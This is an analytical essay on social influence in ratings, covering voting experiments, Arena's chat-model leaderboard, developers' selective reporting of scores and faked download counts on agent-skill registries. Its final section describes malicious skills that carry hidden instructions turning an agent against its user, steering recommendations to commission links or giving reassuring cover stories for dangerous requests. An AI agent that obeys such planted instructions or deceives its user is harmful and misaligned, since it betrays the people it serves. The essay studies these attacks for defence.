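In a later experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits to the 12,207 people who used the site. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not come to match the inverted popularity.

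Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, thinks such mistakes usually correct themselves. He reanalysed six earlier studies, including the music experiments, in which researchers had made a worse option look popular. For the worse option to keep its lead, each new person must choose it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. On a plot of that probability against that share, the curve must lie on or above the diagonal.

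In one of his examples, 15% of people prefer option A when they choose independently, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own preferences and to the crowd's choices, 55% will choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%. The third group therefore sees less support for A, so fewer than half of its members choose it, and the better option eventually takes the lead.

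Van de Rijt found that people in all six studies did not follow the crowd enough to sustain a mistake. In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing actors unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% if one other person had answered correctly. Even in laboratory games where theory predicts that rational players will ignore their own evidence, players relied on it too much for a wrong choice to spread indefinitely. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option won in every trial.

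This is good evidence against permanent cascades, but only where unpopular options are as easy to find as popular ones, which isn't true of a store that lists the most popular chatbots first. Krumme and colleagues simulated the sorted music market for 100,000 plays, about 40 times as long as the real one. Simulated listeners increasingly found better songs, and downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 plays. But the gap between worlds shrank only from 1.2 points to 0.83, while without social influence it almost disappeared. So people in a market can come to choose better products while luck still affects which one leads.

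Self-correction also requires people to recognise the better option when they try it. Most people can recognise a better song, and probably a clumsy summary of a rental contract, but they cannot tell which system has fewer rare safety failures because most of them never see one.

### One random vote on a news site

The music experiments tested what people chose, but in *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how people rate something they have already seen. They worked with an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote.

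A single false up-vote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote it and raised its final rating by 25% on average, MIT News reported. These comments were also 30% more likely to reach a score of at least 10, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* (2014). Viewers did not correct the false vote; they down-voted these comments about as often as untouched ones, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment.

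These percentages represent small absolute changes. Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* reported totals of more than 10 million views and 308,000 votes, or about three votes per 100 views. If the first viewers of untouched comments up-voted at roughly that rate, a 32% increase means about one extra up-vote per 100 first viewers. Comments received about three votes each on average, so a 25% rise in the average score was probably less than one vote.

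So the false up-vote changed the behaviour of only a few viewers. The site did not sort comments by popularity, so the up-vote could not have given a comment more exposure by moving it up the page. It must have influenced viewers who saw the score, which is social influence bias. This was not a cascade in the strict sense, because viewers still voted differently on different comments. There was also no objective measure of a comment's quality, so we cannot tell from the data how often people voted against their own opinion.

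Muchnik and colleagues found the effect in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, fun or general news. Aral suspected that people follow others more on subjective topics. If so, early votes may sway ratings of a chatbot's writing style more than ratings of the accuracy of its contract summaries. This is only a guess, because the experiment was not designed to explain the differences between topics.

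### Why down-votes had no lasting effect

False down-votes led to more down-votes but also to more up-votes, so the final scores were not significantly different from those of untouched comments. Aral described this to MIT News as a correction effect, in which people see a comment with an undeserved negative score and vote it up.

Increased attention could also explain the up-votes that followed false down-votes. Taylor (2013) noted in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a post about the study, that false votes of either kind drew attention to comments and made people more likely to vote. The site's users also up-voted far more than they down-voted. If a down-vote attracts more voters, most of them will vote up, even if none of them means to correct it.

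Suppose 100 people view an untouched comment and five of them vote, four up and one down, for a net score of +3. If the comment instead starts with a false down-vote, seven of 100 viewers vote, five up and two down. The down-vote makes voters more negative, lowering the share of up-votes from 80% to 71%, but their net score is still +3. A false up-vote raises the score both by drawing extra votes and by making voters more positive.

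The researchers observed the same users many times, so they could partly test whether false votes changed who voted. They found little evidence that false votes attracted different types of people, such as habitual up-voters. Similar groups of users did change their proportion of up-votes, so Taylor concludes that a change in opinion explains at least part of the effect. But the researchers could not tell from a vote why someone cast it. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who worked on the music experiments, suggested that friends of a comment's author may have defended it, and asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site.

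Product ratings may not correct unfair criticism as well as this site did. People reading a discussion usually see a comment whatever its score, so those who disagree with a down-vote can respond. A chatbot with a bad first review may get too few new users to correct its rating.

### Random votes on a site that ranks by score

Unlike the news site, Reddit ranks posts and comments partly by their votes. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly gave 93,019 posts an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote between September 2013 and January 2014. They waited up to an hour before casting each vote and recorded the final scores four days later, excluding their own votes.

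An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. Up-voted posts were also 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, though very few posts do. At least half of all posts finished with a score of two or less, so one early vote helped some posts a great deal but had no visible effect on most.

Glenski and Weninger attribute the increase for posts largely to visibility. An up-vote moves a post up the page, more people see it, and most people who vote on Reddit vote up. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because each false vote changed both the post's position and its visible score. *Meta* predicted that bias would be worse on sites that sort by popularity. The 11% average on Reddit is smaller than the 25% on the news site, but the two sites differ too much for this comparison to disprove the prediction.

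The results for comments look more dramatic but are less reliable. A false down-vote lowered a comment's final score by 37% on average, while a false up-vote had no significant average effect. The researchers suggest that a single down-vote can push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default, but they could not test this because they did not record each comment's position on the page.

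The comment groups were also unequal in size. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an up-vote, a down-vote or neither, so each group should have had about 32,000 comments. Instead, 35,704 got up-votes, 31,830 got down-votes and 28,952 got neither. Chance would almost never produce a difference this large, so something probably went wrong in how the software assigned or recorded comments. If the missing comments differed from the others, the 37% figure could be misleading. The groups of posts were almost equal in size, so the results for posts do not have this problem.

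(The paper's introduction gives the number of comments as 128,316, not 96,486. The difference is exactly 31,830, so the larger figure seems to count the down-voted comments twice.)

In another experiment, described by Glenski and Weninger, Lerman and Hogg (2014) asked people to read and rate the same social media posts ranked by different algorithms. Ranking posts by positive votes gave highly inconsistent results because small early differences grew. Random order gave the least biased ratings, but it could discourage people from taking part by showing them many uninteresting posts. An AI store faces the same trade-off because visitors want to see good chatbots first, but new chatbots need visitors before anyone can know whether they are good.

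Asking users is unlikely to help an operator measure how much early votes influence them. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted.

### The closest experiments with AI

The closest AI experiments measured how other opinions affect people's trust in particular AI answers. None of them varied the ratings that people saw before rating a chatbot, so they don't measure how much a displayed average would shift someone's rating.

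Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read film reviews and used a recommendation from an AI model to help decide whether each was positive or negative. Some also saw the opinion of another person who had read the same review.

When people always saw this second opinion, they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but also rejected more of its correct ones. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer and felt more confident about their correct decisions. The effects were greater when the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often, and similar when the researchers attributed the opinions to another AI model.

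In the third experiment, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI when it was wrong, without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so this evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments.

These participants could read the film review themselves, and the second opinion was about the review rather than the AI. Even so, the result suggests that more criticism doesn't necessarily make users safer. Bad reviews of a chatbot might make people reject its good answers as well as its bad ones.

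Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) came closer to a real cascade experiment in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*. For each news story about COVID-19, participants judged whether it was true, saw the verdicts of everyone before them, and then gave a final verdict for the next person to see. Some also saw an AI model's verdict.

The AI's verdict moved people towards its answer whether it was right or wrong. When people saw the verdict before forming their own opinion, it had a larger effect if they could also see other people's verdicts. This is probably because the AI influenced later participants both directly and through the earlier participants it had persuaded. Someone who treats these earlier verdicts as independent will give too much weight to any mistake the AI made.

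This experiment measured trust in news, not ratings of the AI, but its method would suit a study of chatbot ratings. Each person gave a verdict before and after seeing other people's, so the researchers could observe how much those verdicts changed the person's own. In the lease example, the fourth user would give her rating before seeing the 5.0 average, then have a chance to revise it.

People can also treat agreement between AI systems as a reason to trust them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and then showed them advice from one, three or five AI models. Small panels improved accuracy over a single model, but larger panels were no better. When the models largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to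 go along with the models, while wide disagreement confused people.

The researchers had trained all the models on the same 500 cases, so the models' agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisers. Prior ratings have the same weakness if later raters copied earlier ones. The effect of a single dissenter resembles Asch's result, although the tasks were very different. If chatbot users respond in the same way, one visible report of an invented notice period could make them much more careful.

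## Chat-model leaderboards built from user votes

Voters on Arena, the best-known public ranking of chat models, compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them or how anyone else has voted, so they don't see most of what swayed people in those experiments. This blocks the most direct way for early votes to influence later ones, but the ranking is public, and buyers and developers act on it.

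Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company in 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the ranking. By June 2026, the company's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year.

### How a vote becomes a score

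Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes the procedure as of November 2026. A user types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. She can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before choosing the answer she prefers. Arena then reveals the names and picks new models for her next prompt. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

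If the user with the lease pasted it into Arena, she would compare two summaries and might notice that one contained an invented notice period. She would not see a 5.0 average that could make her doubt herself.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each model gets a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

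P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking with 1507 points and Kimi K3 Max was twelfth with 1489, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. Under the formula, this 18-point gap gives the leader a 52.6% chance of winning a vote between the two, ignoring ties.

The formula also lets Arena rank models that users have never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, A's score is about 70 points higher. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. This works only if preferences are consistent in that way, and they may not be when one model is better at code and another at writing.

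Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the votes at once. Its early rankings used Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts scores after every contest, so the order of the results matters. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain that if true values exist, scores fitted to all the votes settle on them, but scores updated one vote at a time never do. A joint fit gives the first hundred votes no more weight than the last hundred, so an unlucky start fades as fast as it would among independent ratings.

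### What hiding the names prevents

A voter who sees no earlier score cannot be influenced by it. A model also cannot gain votes from its position in a list, because Arena chooses which models to pair. Arena also uses a form of delayed display. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it lists a public model only once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

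Even after a thousand votes in evenly matched contests, a model's score has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which is more than the gap between first and twelfth place. The leading models have far more votes. Claude Fable 5, for example, had 27,189 votes and a margin of five points.

Regular users may recognise a model from its tone or layout, and even a few of them could affect the ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, but 5% of voters recognise one of them and always vote for it. That model will win 52.5% of the votes and score about 17 points higher than the other. If those voters favour it because it tops the ranking, earlier votes are influencing later ones even though the names are hidden. How often this happens on Arena is unknown. Someone who can recognise a model can also promote it dishonestly, and Arena's *How It Works* lists the company's publications on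 such attacks and how to limit them.

It is also unclear how much voters would change their minds if they saw the models' names. A good test would show people the same answers with the right names, the wrong names or none. Saraf and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with AI judges in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to judge blog posts the three models had written. The label "Claude" tended to raise a post's scores and "Gemini" to lower them, whichever model wrote it. False labels shifted the share of preference votes by up to 50 percentage points. That is a good reason to hide names from AI judges, but people may react differently.

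Arena keeps votes for research from its named comparisons, where people can see which models they are judging. Comparing these with the blind votes would not settle the question, because people choose the models in named comparisons and probably pick ones they already have opinions about. Arena could instead show the names to a random sample of voters in ordinary battles and leave their votes out of the ranking.

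Two other public comparison sites also hide the models' names. The French Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA, where people talk to two unnamed models and choose between them. They then see the models' names and an estimate of the energy used. The site collects mostly French-language conversations, which are scarce in other datasets. SEAL Showdown belongs to Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and collects votes from Scale's network of contributors. It can break down its rankings by characteristics such as language and profession.

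These sites block the same routes of influence from early votes to later ones as Arena does, but their voters differ, so each site has its own selection effects. If a model does well with all three groups of voters, its rank is less likely to depend on the tastes of one group. Agreement between the sites would still be weak evidence about faults that no voter can see.

### How the public ranking affects buyers and developers

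People who choose a model from Arena's ranking are following a crowd, which is often sensible. The ranking combines thousands of judgements that people made without seeing each other's, so it is much better evidence than a thousand subscriptions from people who mostly copied the first two subscribers.

Buyers can still read too much into a leaderboard rank. A law firm might try the first- and twelfth-ranked models on its own leases and find that the twelfth makes fewer mistakes. If it buys the leader anyway because of its rank, it is giving more weight to a 52.6% preference among voters, on prompts mostly unrelated to leases, than to its own test. But the purchase won't raise the leader's score, whereas in a store that sorts by installs it would make the leader look better to the next buyer.

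Developers also respond to the ranking. LMArena has stated that users' preferences have already changed how labs train models and which models they release. If voters like flattery, or long answers with headings and bold text, developers can raise their scores by training models to produce more of it. Even if each vote is honest and independent, later voters will choose between models that have adapted to earlier voters' tastes. Hiding the models' names cannot prevent this influence.

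Arena tries to remove part of this effect with a method it calls style control. According to Arena's description, the regression that produces the scores also includes the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. If longer answers win more often, whichever model wrote them, the regression attributes those extra wins to length. The correction covers only the features Arena measures, so a friendly tone or unwarranted confidence could still win votes. It may also remove credit for some real quality, since a summary of a lease is sometimes longer because it leaves less out.

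In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena was a version that the company had customised to appeal to human voters, which the label "Experimental" did not make clear. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Until then, anyone who chose Llama 4 for its rank was relying on votes for a different version.

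### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a wider criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, based on data from two million battles and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images.

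LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Neither side was neutral, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. The table lists the main disagreements alongside Arena's current policy.

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply | Policy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test privately | A few favoured companies; no academic lab did so from January to March 2025 | Any developer, as far as capacity allows; Cohere itself tested nine models | Developers may test several variants each |
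| Whether this was secret | The policy on testing several variants was unstated | Rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 | The policy states it openly |
| Open models' share of the data | 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones | 40.9% for open models together | Sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| Same model entered twice | Scores of 1052 and 1069 | A difference within the margin of error | Scores from private testing count as preliminary at first |
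| Training on Arena data | Win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | That test has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it isn't Arena | Arena shares conversations with developers of unreleased models |
| Retired models | 205 stopped appearing, but the official list had only 47 | Promised to mark retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The dispute over open models was mostly about which models to count as open. The researchers' two figures add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. On secrecy, LMArena had a published policy on unreleased models, but it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants. That suggests the old version had not made this clear, and a small lab could easily have missed the opportunity.

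The training result is harder to dismiss than LMArena's answer implies. The test, ArenaHard, uses an AI judge, but the researchers report a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's rankings. The same training helped little on other tasks. This is fairly good evidence that developers can use Arena data to improve their models on Arena-style prompts in particular, though it doesn't show how many points the models would gain on the real leaderboard.

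### How much a developer gains by choosing its best score

Even identical models get slightly different scores by chance, so a developer that enters many models and publishes only the highest score will tend to publish a lucky one. If 27 copies of a model each get 1,000 votes in even contests, each score will typically be off by about 11 points, and the highest will on average be about 22 points too high.

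More votes reduce this error. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The simple calculation above gives about 14 for the same case, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable for identical models.

Singh and colleagues reported larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 from 20. LMArena objected that the original chart drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, reports that LMArena's own simulation of identical submissions produced an effect about a tenth as large. The paper's main text now describes simulated battles and Bradley–Terry scores, so the 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier version.

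Much of the disagreement is about whether the variants are the same. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance produces after 3,000 votes. But developers normally test versions that differ, and voters may really prefer some of them. Only the developers and Arena have the private scores that would show how much the scores of such versions vary.

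The researchers tested both cases on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a small image-reading model, which finished 17 points apart with four other models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so LMArena is right that the result does not show a fault in the scoring. It does show that models can finish a few places apart without differing at all. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their margins of error overlap slightly, but the gap more likely reflects a real difference in voters' preferences.

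LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is useful. That is true if the version voters like most also works best. If it doesn't, as critics of the customised Llama 4 entry suspected, more votes will not correct the score, because voters do prefer that version. Testing several versions is also unfair to a developer that enters only one.

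Selective reporting is different from a cascade. Every voter can judge honestly and independently, and the published score can still be too high because the developer chose which results to make public. Publishing every variant's score would reveal selective reporting, but hiding earlier votes would not prevent it. Fresh votes on the released model would correct a lucky score, but they would not correct a cascade if the new voters could see the old result.

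Arena has partly adopted the second remedy. It marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. In its reply, Arena set the threshold at 2,000 votes for cases where a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, but the current policy gives no figure. If Arena pools old and new votes, 2,000 new ones would reduce the 22-point error in the example to about seven points, while counting only votes cast after release would remove it.

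Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to cap the number a developer could test at once, perhaps at three. The current policy does neither, and Arena still privately gives developers the results for their unreleased models. But it has tightened its rules for cases like Llama 4. A developer that wants an early public score must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

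### Unequal exposure

Arena also shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. LMArena answered that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Arena's scores depend on how often a model wins and against whom, so extra exposure makes a score more precise but does not directly raise the model's rank. It would do so in a store that ranks by installs. Arena also reweights the votes to offset unequal sampling. But a model that appears more often gives its developer more prompts to learn from, which may help the developer's next model win. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data in the study.

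This may have changed since 2025. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of an adjustment, while the current policy mentions only "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". LMArena has published its ranking code in *Arena Rank*, so outsiders can check the method, but it releases only part of the votes, so they cannot fully check the results.

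### What preference votes can show about safety

A vote on Arena records which of two answers someone preferred. It can capture safety problems that are visible in the answer, such as an invented clause in a lease, if the voter knows enough to spot them. Votes capture rare failures very poorly, even when voters are careful and independent.

In the earlier example, one assistant fails harmfully once in 1,000 uses and the other once in 10,000. Suppose they are otherwise equally good, and that voters notice every failure and vote against it. The more dangerous assistant would lose about one extra vote in 2,200 and score about a third of a point lower. The leading model's margin of error in September was five points either way, so the difference would be too small to detect in the ranking.

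For some risks, the votes may favour the less safe model. Someone who asks for a convincing scam message also judges the answers, and is unlikely to vote for a model that refuses. Users do make dangerous requests, and Arena took 735 of them from 180,000 real conversations between people and AI models to build a separate safety test.

That test, which Arena published on 3 December 2026, does not use votes. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena gave the requests to 15 open-weight models working as agents in an offline environment. Each model attempted each request five times, and other AI models judged whether it had helped. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. The test did not include closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

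Arena has also added an alignment ranking, based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's models held several of the top places in the preliminary results and Claude Fable came ninth. A month earlier, Claude Fable 5 had led the overall ranking by votes. The two rankings may cover different models and versions, but a buyer who used the vote ranking to judge alignment could be badly wrong.

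Averaged across the models, 28.8% of the dangerous requests succeeded at least once in five attempts, nearly twice the rate for a single run, so a single comparison would miss some failures. Some models also began carrying out the request before refusing it in words, so a voter who read only the final answer would have seen a refusal.

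## Install counts read as a sign of safety, by people and by AI agents

Unlike a vote on Arena, an install count involves no judgement of how well a product worked. Registries of agent skills, the add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, show these counts for software that may be able to read a user's email or run commands on her computer. In 2026, security researchers twice faked a count on one of these registries, and real users installed their test skills.

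### What a skill can do and what users can see

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts for it to run. Once a user installs a skill, the agent follows the instructions with whatever access the agent already has. A skill for filing leases may therefore be able to read every document on the user's computer, and a malicious one could send them to a stranger. *ClawdPwned*, a 2026 conference paper, lists credit card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets among the things a malicious skill could steal.

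Many skills are for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Anyone can publish a skill on its registry, ClawHub, which shows each one's download count. Other registries, such as skills.sh, link to skills that developers keep on the code-hosting site GitHub. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that ClawHub had 18,412 skills and skills.sh had 86,800 on 9 March 2026.

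Users can see little of what a skill can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings on ClawHub and another registry, skillsmp. Seven in ten contained evidence of at least one powerful ability, such as running commands, changing files or using stored passwords. Skill developers can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable settings included such a list, and 59% of those lists were incomplete. The download count is therefore one of the few facts users have for judging a skill.

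### Two faked download counts on ClawHub

In late January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a ClawHub skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people think like Elon Musk. He told The Stack that he had pushed its download count above 4,000. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the test. A blog post by Lier, *The #1 Downloaded ClawdBot Skill Was a Backdoor*, gives a second-hand total of 16 developers in eight hours.

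The skill did no damage. It told users they had been hacked, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. In a notice preserved on Playbooks' *What Would Elon Do?* page, O'Reilly wrote that the original sent only an anonymous signal to count how often it ran. O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger responded quickly and began releasing fixes.

By March, ClawHub was limiting how often it counted downloads from the same user, but researchers at the security company Silverfort found a way around the limits. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how they published a skill for managing Outlook email and meetings, then requested more than 20,000 fake downloads. Within minutes, the skill was first in its category.

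Over the next six days, it ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Each time, it sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. A real attacker could have taken passwords instead. Silverfort reported the fault on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

The 3,900 figure counts runs rather than people. An agent that used the skill every hour would run it 144 times in six days, so 27 such agents could produce the total, although the spread across 50 cities suggests there were more. Neither test included an identical skill with an accurate download count, so it is unclear how many people would have installed either skill without the false downloads. ClawHub also placed popular skills higher in its search results, so the false downloads changed both the number people saw and how easily they found the skill.

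O'Reilly thinks the number itself mattered: "Users see a high download count and assume popularity equals safety." That would be reasonable if each downloader had some evidence about the skill. Even a wrong cascade starts with a few real private signals, but Silverfort's 20,000 downloads contained none. Each real user who then installed the skill added a genuine download to the count.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk report in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* that many malicious skills published by actual attackers also had significant download counts before ClawHub removed them. The researchers don't establish how many of those downloads were real.

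### Whether popular skills are safer

Even an accurate install count is a useful sign of safety only if popular skills are safer than unpopular ones. The findings of two 2026 studies appear to conflict on whether they are.

In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI models to audit the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. They marked 30.4% as "conditional", meaning that a person should review them. When they divided the skills into 25 groups by download rank, this share stayed between about 20% and 35%, with no sign that more popular skills did better. They concluded that downloads are not a reliable guide to security.

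Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned all of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh for three critical problems: malicious code, suspicious downloads, and hidden instructions that turn an agent against its user. They found at least one of these problems in 13.4% of the skills on ClawHub and in none of the top 100 on skills.sh.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Guo and colleagues write that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes the 59.8% that passed with minor findings. The three categories they report add up to the whole sample, so the audit apparently rejected no skill outright. A "conditional" verdict could mean merely that a skill's description didn't quite match its code, which is much less serious than theft.

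The samples also differ. Guo and colleagues looked only at roughly the top seventh of ClawHub, so they could not compare popular skills with little-used ones. They sampled it on 16 March, the day Silverfort reported that anyone could fake the counts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compared the top of one registry with all of another, so the difference might come from the registries rather than popularity. They acknowledge this but still warn users not to treat popularity as a sign of safety.

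They found no critical problems in the top 100 skills, but they also used those skills as their legitimate set for measuring false alarms, so they partly assumed the skills were safe. Finding no critical problems in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Holzbauer and colleagues' data allow a partial check of whether popular skills are safer. They recorded the results of Snyk's scanner across skills.sh, where it failed 7.7% of 46,414 skills. If the top 100 had the same rate, the chance of finding no failures among them would be about one in 3,000. But the scanner may also fail skills for less serious faults, such as careless handling of passwords, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found in 5% of the top 100. If so, popular skills might be hardly any safer than the rest.

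Scanner errors make all of these results harder to interpret. Across ClawHub and skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that different scanners flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of skills. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

The researchers then examined the GitHub projects around 2,887 skills that two scanners had flagged. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious, so most flags are probably false alarms. However, an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the sample did not include ClawHub. Scanners also miss real threats. Judson and Hess (2026) report in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that they got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

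AI auditors disagree as well. When Guo and colleagues had eight models audit the 20 most downloaded skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 45% as conditional and GPT-5.2-Codex marked 5%. Nex-N1, the model they used for the full audit, marked two of the 20. If the true rate among these skills were 30%, as in the full sample, it would mark two or fewer about 3% of the time. So ClawHub's 20 most downloaded skills may have fewer problems than the rest, but this is weak evidence.

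False alarms can hide a real link between popularity and safety. Suppose 4% of little-used skills and 1% of popular ones are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills but also flags 25% of harmless ones. It will flag about 28% of the little-used skills and 26% of the popular ones, even though the little-used skills are four times as likely to be malicious. The steady 20–35% in SkillProbe could hide a similar difference.

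Pandey and colleagues come closest to answering the question because they measured malicious intent separately from exposure, which is the damage a skill could do regardless of its author's intent. They scanned skills in July and August 2026, excluding the most popular skills and those with hardly any users. The table shows their results alongside the others.

| Study | Skills | What counts as a problem | Result by popularity |
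|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Top 2,500 on ClawHub | Findings that need human review | About 20–35% at every download rank |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Top 100 on skills.sh; all of ClawHub | Critical problems | 0% of the top 100; 13.4% of ClawHub |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 62,219 on skills.sh | A flag from at least one scanner | 16.2% of skills with over 1,000 installs; 19.3% overall |
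| Pandey and colleagues, intent | 6,309 on ClawHub and skillsmp | Signs of malicious intent | Falls from 4.6% to 2.0% with downloads on ClawHub; no trend with stars on skillsmp |
| Pandey and colleagues, exposure | The same 6,309 | At least moderate exposure, or a specific risk | Rises from 62.4% to 69.6% on ClawHub and from 35.5% to 42.6% on skillsmp |

On ClawHub, choosing from the most downloaded group of skills instead of the least downloaded reduced the chance of getting a suspected malicious one from about one in 22 to one in 50. That is still a poor risk for software with access to a user's passwords. The most popular skills were also slightly more dangerous if something went wrong, because they tended to do more. Popularity is at best weak evidence of an author's intentions, and a high count is no reason to assume that a skill has limited access.

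### Why users seldom notice a harmful skill that works

Ratings based on experience might correct a misleading install count, but only if users can tell that a skill has harmed them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified five harmful skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May 2026. One of them, money-radar, compared banks, brokers and crypto exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It gave the advertised advice, but it also instructed the agent to always use links that earned the skill's publisher a commission.

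A user who asks money-radar for a broker gets a plausible recommendation and a working link. She cannot tell from the answer whether the commission influenced it, so she might honestly give the skill five stars. Rare failures go unrated because few users see them. But a skill like this can harm every user every time without giving any of them a private signal of the harm, so honest ratings cannot expose it.

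Some users might notice an unexpected action, but a few sessions reveal little of what a skill can do. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of their listings in an isolated test environment. Half of the skills could run commands, but only about one in twelve did so while the researchers were recording. An ordinary user without monitoring tools would see less.

Permission requests don't help much either. O'Reilly told The Stack that the assistant asks for approval so often that people stop reading and click "Allow". A malicious skill can also instruct the agent to give a reassuring reason for a dangerous request, and users may trust the explanation because it comes from their own assistant.

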